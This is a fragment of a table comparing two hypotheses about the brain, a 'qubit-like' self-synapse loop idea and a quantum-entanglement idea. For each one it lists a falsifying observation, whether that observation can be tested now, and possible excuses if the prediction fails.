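| Qubit-like (Burger) | Neurons with self-synapses never keep a pulse circulating at a fixed interval, wherever researchers test them | Yes, by triggering single cells and searching existing recordings | The right neurons are rare, or loop only when the brain calls on them |
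| Quantum | Living neural tissue never carries entanglement between two qubits, however researchers connect them | No, the experiment is still at the planning stage | The qubits were connected to the wrong part of the cell, or the quantum state was sealed off from outside |
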